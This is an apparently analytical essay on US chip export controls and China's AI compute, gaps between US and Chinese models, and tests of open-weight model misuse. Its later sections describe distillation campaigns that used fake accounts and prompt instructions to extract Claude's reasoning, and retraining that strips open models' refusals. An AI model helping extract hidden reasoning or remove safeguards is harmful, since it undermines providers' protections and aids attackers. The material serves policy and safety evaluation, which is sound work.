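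Estimates of remote access are no more certain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that it supplied more than a third of China's compute. In November, using a new model, ChinaTalk put the share at about a fifth, even though data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese had added about 700,000 H100-equivalents since January. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60%, which would make rented chips over a third of the total. The Institute and ChinaTalk roughly agree on the number of rented chips, at 1.1 and 1.2 million respectively, but disagree more about how much other compute China has.

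An average also understates how much rented chips matter to the leading laboratories. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips in one place, and rented clusters tend to be much larger than domestic ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants is in three sites in Johor. That concentration should make the identified capacity fairly easy to police, but it is weak evidence about capacity that intermediaries rent under other names.

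Smuggling and renting may provide nearly half of China's compute, but how much of the controls' effect they offset also depends on how many chips the controls blocked.

### What Huawei, SMIC and CXMT can supply

China's chipmakers have a large share of the Chinese market but a small share of the world's computing power. Huawei took a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to figures from the broker Everbright Securities reported in Hindustan Times. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese makers together accounted for 40% of supply in 2025 and could reach nearly 90% in 2028.

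Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of America's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that even in a very generous scenario, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. In that scenario, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but Nvidia's output grows much faster.

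Chinese chipmakers' market share in China can also rise without them selling more chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones. If a new rule cuts the foreign purchases to 10, the domestic share rises from 40% to 80%, even though total purchases fall from 100 chips to 50. Market-share forecasts like UBS's therefore need a forecast of total supply beside them. Market shares probably also leave out smuggled and rented chips, which would make domestic makers look more important than they are.

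Two bottlenecks limit production. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't produce the most advanced chips and is adding capacity slowly, largely because it has trouble getting high-end tools. The Council on Foreign Relations describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres, the generation it had reached by July 2022, though Huawei's 2023 phone used a chip made with an improved version of that process.

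Memory may be the tighter limit. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and that the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

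Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But an earlier launch would not relieve the memory shortage.

### How much of this growth the controls caused

China wanted its own chips long before the export controls of October 2022. It set up its first large state semiconductor fund in 2014, and its 2017 plan aimed for a world-leading AI industry by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes state support for every layer of the industry, from chips to applications, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. Some of Huawei's growth would surely have happened without the controls.

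Nvidia still had 90% of the market after eight years of Chinese subsidies, because Chinese laboratories bought the better chip with the better software. The controls gave them a reason to accept a worse one, so the switch to domestic chips is hard to attribute to industrial policy alone. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the latest restrictions had "made everyone more determined to switch to domestic replacement".

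If SMIC and CXMT are already selling everything they can make, though, extra demand mostly raises prices and profits until they can expand. Controls on tools and memory slow that expansion, as officials intended. The December 2024 rules were partly meant to impair the development of an independent Chinese chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The controls on tools and memory therefore hold back the same Chinese chipmakers that the controls on finished chips encourage. ITIF's proposal to restrict the tools and sell the chips follows from this distinction.

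The graphics cards and the applications for 1.12 million H200s suggest that many of Huawei's customers wanted to go back to Nvidia in 2026, but Beijing stopped them. By then, the protected market for domestic chips depended at least as much on Beijing's decision as on American controls, although Chinese officials might have decided differently if the United States had been a reliable supplier.

The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers and brought some investment forward. There is much less reason to think they raised China's output of advanced chips, since access to foreign tools and memory would have helped SMIC and Huawei a great deal. The claim that the controls sped up self-sufficiency is therefore more convincing for Chinese companies' purchases than for production capability.

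### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on rented chips that the Commerce Department announced on 15 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should ensure that nobody can evade existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". By then, Commerce was under heavy criticism for stalling action against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang had just resigned from Nvidia over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

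The rule took effect on 19 November. It limits unlicensed access to 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles), or roughly 750 H100s. The engineers with the suitcases would have exceeded this limit, since 300 servers with the usual eight chips each would have 2,400 in total.

Linked data centres count together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. They also can't avoid it by renting through an intermediary. If an operator won't identify its customers, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, National Law Review notes. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or face export restrictions themselves, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI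 Chips Abroad* (2026).

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. It also narrows a procedure, introduced in January 2025, that let foundries and packaging companies show that a Chinese designer's chip did not need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says some of these changes were unexpected and will affect many industries.

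The rule has several loopholes. As written, it does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips there, though ChinaTalk expects officials to fix this. It also exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what a user sees next in an app or shop. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a chip is being used to rank videos or train a model.

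Its legal basis is also open to challenge. The Commerce Department had long said that its rules did not cover computing services, and it had asked Congress to pass a law expanding its authority. WilmerHale reads that request as a sign that the department thought it needed such a law.

### The first weeks

Chinese companies' statements are the best-sourced evidence of an effect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years, and that it was training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips. These are forecasts by managers who have investors to reassure and may find export controls a convenient explanation for slow progress. On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East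 Asian organisations on the Entity List.

Press reports describe the more dramatic effects. Reuters reported that Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had missed a November release date for its GLM-5.5 model and might not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information reported that Moonshot AI had dropped a $150 million deal to lease capacity in Indonesia. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing chip shipments to Chinese designers including ByteDance and Baidu. Bloomberg reported a surplus of computing capacity in the region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

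The timing of some of these events weakens the case that the rule caused them. A laboratory that planned to release a model in November would normally have finished most of its training before the rule took effect on the 19th. Zhipu might have lost the compute it needed for final training or for serving users, or the model might have been late for other reasons. Oracle reportedly cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, before the rule came out, because American officials had raised concerns.

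Idle chips in Johor are more plausibly an effect of the rule. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly told customers that they won't sell to anyone who rents any capacity to Chinese companies, even amounts far below the limit. American exporters were similarly cautious after the 2007 rule. Data-centre operators in the region had bought chips to serve Chinese customers and now have to find other customers. If they do, the surplus will be temporary.

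There is little hard evidence yet that Chinese companies are ordering more domestic chips. However, Hindustan Times says companies such as Tencent are likely to spend much more on them in 2027, and executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese laboratories will have to rely more on domestic chips. SMIC and CXMT may not be able to fill new orders quickly. The founder of one company that builds applications on existing models says such companies have barely noticed the rule.

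Nvidia has lost little so far. Its forecast of $130 billion in fourth-quarter revenue assumes no data-centre sales to China. An analyst quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily said that North American cloud companies are still short of compute and can buy much of what China would have bought.

The rule's effect on China's compute will not be visible for months. Existing operators have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and officials will decide applications case by case and have not published the factors they will weigh. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation in the same weeks, so if Chinese models fall behind, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

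Enforcement is uncertain too. A week after the rule came out, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, which made ChinaTalk doubt that Commerce would use its new powers. Beijing could also replace about half of the computing power China rents abroad by letting in the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong, each of which calculates roughly as fast as an H100.

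## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

Limiting China's compute lengthens the American lead only if Chinese laboratories build weaker models than they otherwise would have. Critics warned that the controls could end America's lead, but so far it has held. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Analysts disagree more about how far behind the Chinese models are, with estimates for 2026 ranging from about four to nine months.

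### How a gap becomes a number of months

Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Epoch combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since early 2023, Epoch calculates how long ago the best American model was at the level of the best Chinese model so far, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

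A gap calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then falls. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, so the gap reached 14 months before it fell. At the end of 2025 the gap was growing again, because no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 1.5 points below o3, but Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, which included the scores of both o3 and the newer GPT-5. An error in one model's score can therefore change the gap on a given day by months, so the long-run average is more reliable.

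The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), adapted a method from school testing. It treats models as students with an ability θ and tasks as exam questions with a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

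In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. V4 scored 800 on its scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times V4's. On a task that V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

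### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, half of CAISI's figure for roughly the same period. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch had earlier found that the gap between open and closed models was similar to the gap between Chinese and American ones.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI included benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which use non-public questions.

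| Benchmark | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on the public questions and far behind on the non-public ones. This may be because DeepSeek trained V4, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions, or because the non-public benchmarks test skills at which V4 is worse. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and might prefer a large gap, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

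American laboratories also report inflated scores for their models. SPAR (2026), a research project that checked 194 self-reported scores against independent ones, found that laboratories' own scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. If so, comparing laboratories' self-reported scores should not favour China much. Chinese models may still do worse on unfamiliar tasks. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech suspects that they do, partly because the Chinese model Yi did worse when testers gave it new questions.

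The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the benchmark. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came first in a contest where people vote on web-page designs. But it solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

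Percentages can also make a gap look smaller than it is, because even a much better model can gain only a few points near the top of a benchmark. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models trailed by 3% on the benchmark LiveBench, down from 9% in May, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's missed 14% more points than Anthropic's.

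Nearly all these estimates date a model from its public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to correct for this, which would raise Epoch's average gap to nine months. The correction is the writer's personal estimate, since outsiders rarely know when a lab finished a model.

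Part of the 18-point gap may come from new tests. Artificial Analysis revised its method shortly before the November scores, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. When models improve faster, a follower can also be fewer months behind than before but further behind in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put K3 at least four and probably six months behind. He thought this was fewer months than before but that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in each one.

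China does better on cost. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price it could find, and V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A model with a lower price per token (a short piece of text) may still cost more overall if it needs more tokens to finish a task. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* made this complaint about K3.

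*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A customer with ordinary software work may not care that a better model exists, so Chinese companies can win business without matching the best American models.

### The gap at the dates of the main controls

| Date | State of the controls | Estimated gap |
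|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip rules | None available; Epoch's data start in January 2023 |
| October 2023 | Washington tightens the limits | At least 7 months (Epoch) |
| May 2024 | The October 2023 limits apply | 14 months, then a fall (Epoch) |
| December 2025 | A month before Washington opens H200 sales | At least 8 months (Epoch) |
| April 2026 | Washington allows H200 sales; Beijing discourages purchases | 8 months (CAISI) |
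| July 2026 | Chinese companies can still legally rent chips abroad | 4 to 6 months (thezvi, for Kimi K3) |
| Late November 2026 | Remote-access rule in force | Up to 9 months (Tom's Hardware) |

The figures in the table come from different methods, so the change from eight months in April to four or six in July does not show that the gap narrowed. The last figure is a projection of what could happen if Chinese laboratories lose access to both chips and distillation. Tom's Hardware started from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September.

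The gap does not follow the controls closely. It was widest seven months after the United States tightened them in October 2023, but GPT-4, which caused that peak, had come out before the change. A rule could also affect models long after it comes into force, because laboratories keep using chips they already have and training takes time.

A roughly steady gap counts against the claims that the controls have made the American lead grow year after year or have provoked a Chinese effort strong enough to overtake America. But the gap could be steady whether the controls worked or did nothing. In the toy model of drafting, a tighter control widens the gap only until it settles at a new level. To detect that widening, analysts would need to know the gap before the control, and Epoch's data start three months too late.

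The measurements also reflect the controls as officials enforced them, so they are weak evidence of what stricter controls would have done. Export versions of Nvidia's chips were on sale until late 2023, and foreign data centres were open to Chinese customers until November 2026.

### What DeepSeek's R1 did and did not prove

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in text before answering. Many people took it as proof that Chinese engineers could make up for a lack of chips, or that the export controls had failed.

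According to Gupta and Reddie, DeepSeek used permitted chips. Heim thought the chips on sale until October 2023 were as good as the banned ones. R1 is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the first export rules than of what a laboratory can do with poor hardware.

DeepSeek still trained R1 with impressive efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 4 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Yet R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, while GPT-4 scored 125.8. The American company xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1. Grok 3 came out a month after R1 and scored slightly lower.

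American laboratories could also train models efficiently. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored about the same as R1 and took only slightly more compute to train. By then OpenAI also had GPT-5, which scored 150.

DeepSeek fell further behind the frontier after R1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out five weeks after R1 and beat it by about two points. In December 2025 DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6, more than nine points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the month before. R1's benchmark scores made it look more commercially useful than it was, though Cloutier and colleagues surely go too far when they claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

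DeepSeek's R1 showed that a laboratory using permitted chips could get close to the frontier, contrary to any expectation that the first chip rules would prevent this.

### Distillation as a reason the gap is small

The gap is surprisingly small given how much less compute Chinese laboratories have. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distillation from American models is one possible explanation.

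On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax generated roughly 13 million of them, mostly to learn coding. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

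Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers and named at least seven Chinese laboratories. The table shows the report's figures, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and daily averages calculated from them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
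| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July | 56,000 |

DeepSeek's total is much smaller than Alibaba's, but its daily rate in the two weeks Anthropic counted was more than half of Alibaba's average. The rise in Alibaba's total since June could reflect more distillation, better detection or both.

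According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then used the reasoning to train its Qwen models. Reasoning is valuable for training because a student model can learn from the steps how to solve similar problems. Moonshot allegedly sent some of its own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek used a similar tactic, according to the report.

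The company making these accusations competes with the laboratories it names and supports tighter controls on China. The US government has backed the general charge. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other agencies said six Chinese companies had systematically extracted data from American models since 2024. That period includes the months before R1's release, but the overlap doesn't establish that DeepSeek distilled R1 from an American model.

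Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba did not respond when Chen and Zhang (2026) asked it for comment for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who attributed the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. He also said that distillation is common across the industry, which is true but does not address the charge of using fake accounts. Anthropic's September report later named SenseTime as well.

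Even accurate counts of exchanges don't measure how much distillation improves a model. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it. The Institute for Progress estimates, from scarce evidence, that distillation is worth about six and a half months of progress.

Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a model's performance. The White House said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable, but some experts were sceptical. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, which left Moonshot little time to use it except at the end of training. Thezvi thinks distillation helped but falls far short of explaining K3's performance, since K3 was also the largest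 open-weight model yet released. An unofficial early estimate put its score on Epoch's index exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

### Closing off the models' reasoning

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to spot attempts to extract it. For one recent model, Anthropic lets only the organisation that made the original request reuse the reasoning, which makes it harder to pass between fake accounts. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI claims that testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

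Neither company has published an independent audit of these figures. Anthropic counts the reasoning that distillers extract from its own service, so its figure would not include distillers who moved to another provider or found a method it cannot detect. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

Distillers can also learn from what remains visible. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Coding is especially hard to protect because a programmer using Claude has to see the code it writes and most of the actions it takes, and a rival can run copied code to check whether it works. The safeguards may therefore protect mathematics more than software, where Chinese models seem to have gained most from drafting.

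Ordinary users also lose access to the full reasoning, which makes it harder for them to find out why a model gave a wrong answer. Some developers had to change their software to keep it working with the new protections, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block. It reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a company that sends a million requests could still have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked.

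### The belief that China is catching up

The German broadcaster DW wrote in July 2026 that China had gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". Epoch has never measured a gap longer than 14 months, so most of that apparent catch-up comes from DW's starting figure of five years.

News reports have also mistaken results on hacking tasks for measures of general ability. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, cited a British government estimate that the gap on such tasks was shrinking as evidence that Chinese models were catching up in general. Tom's Hardware described a gap of six to seven months as a difference in "intelligence", though Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only cyber ability.

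Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford-based think tank GovAI, argues that beliefs about the gap influence American policy more than measurements of it do. People in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but nobody could say how far ahead would be enough. She describes a lasting "DeepSeek shock", in which people accept that Chinese models score lower but suspect that China has some hidden advantage.

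Many of the advantages people attribute to China have little to do with the best models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Few Chinese researchers have gone home, either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

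Qian's evidence about motives comes mainly from conversations and public debate, so it can't show how much any decision depended on a mistaken belief. The worry also has some basis. A seven-month lead is short if a government is considering a six-month pause, and a Chinese model can be dangerous or commercially successful even if it trails American ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. On that view, the difference between a four-month lead and a nine-month lead matters a great deal.

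A larger measured lead will not settle the argument if nobody has said what lead would be sufficient. The belief that China is catching up can also lead to different policies. After K3 came out, the Commerce Department reviewed Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Thezvi complains that each time a strong Chinese model appears, others argue that America should sell China more compute.

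## Tests and incident reports on attackers' use of open-weight models

The important question about misuse is how much a downloaded model adds to what attackers could already do. Blumenthal and Hawley warned in June 2023 that people would use leaked weights for fraud, malware and harassment, and some people have. But criminals also use search engines and commercial chatbots, so examples of misuse don't show that open weights have made attacks more common or more damaging.

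### Marginal uplift and the choice of comparison

Marginal uplift can be written as

marginal uplift = success rate with the new model − success rate with the best alternative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices succeed at a harmful task 5% of the time with a search engine, 8% with a closed model that sometimes refuses, and 9% with a new open-weight model. The open model adds four percentage points over search but only one over the closed model. If we compared it only with search, we would attribute to open release some harm that people would have done with closed models anyway.

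An open-weight model can be more useful to an attacker than a more capable closed one, because people can remove the open model's safeguards, whereas a closed model's provider can refuse requests or close the account. Government testers usually switch off closed models' external safeguards to measure full ability, so their results may overstate what an attacker facing those safeguards could do with a closed model, and therefore understate what open weights add.

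### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars for computing and could retrain the model but not build it from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and hacking, and compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight Chinese models.

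In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. It never beat o3 at hacking. All the models failed every simulated network attack unless they received hints. The researchers estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but that many on a live system would probably alert the defenders.

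OpenAI treats a model as High risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before release whether attackers could raise the model to that level, and its safety advisers concluded that they could not. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

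OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but the comparison exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do, because the researchers retrained only gpt-oss and compared its worst case with unmodified rivals. They may still have underestimated what attackers could do with gpt-oss, since they used fairly simple tools and small training datasets.

A more serious problem with judging each release only by what it adds is that small increases accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raise the best open model's score by three points, every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little, even though together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend also assessing absolute risk. A favourable verdict also goes out of date quickly, because it doesn't cover later models.

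### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Safeguards are easier to remove if the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could keep such knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

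The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks but much worse on harmless biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They still lacked this knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

However, a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined supplying information this way with retraining the model. So filtering helps most against novices who don't know what to look for. Today's leading open models are also far larger than those in the experiment, and may be able to infer more of what the filter removed.

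OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some of the training data on a subject doesn't stop a model from learning it. When training gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half, but the model did as well on biology tests as would be expected from its general ability. Most facts about a subject probably still appear in at least one document after half of the documents are removed. Filtering is also less promising for hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is what any good programmer needs to know.

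### The randomised biology trial

Test scores don't show whether a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

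Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of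 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results fit a modest benefit from AI better than no benefit or a transformative one.

All the models in the trial were closed, with their safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore measured uplift relative to the internet, not the additional uplift of open weights over closed models. The results are still relevant to open weights, because a closed model without classifiers resembles an equally capable open model whose safeguards have been removed. Open models available that summer would probably not have helped novices more than the trial's models did, since the trial included o3 and even the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall.

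Later models may help more. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute found that models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on some open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and were getting better at giving real-time help in the laboratory. But models were already beating experts on written biology tests at the time of the trial, and the novices in it still struggled. Another trial would be needed to find out whether better scores now mean better results in the laboratory.

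### Government tests of hacking ability

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can carry out the whole attack on a computer. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, four to seven months behind closed ones. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

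The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest could be done by a technically minded beginner, and the hardest need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 matched one from five months earlier. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

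V4 did worse on the simulated network than the headline range implies. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when new, so V4 must have been more than seven months behind the frontier on this test. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The institute also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

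Open models' lower prices partly offset this. At advertised rates, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus, but repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

An American government evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), reached a similar estimate. It found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, while its general ability was about six months behind. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. A refusal rule that stopped attackers would also hinder legitimate security testers, who write exploits too.

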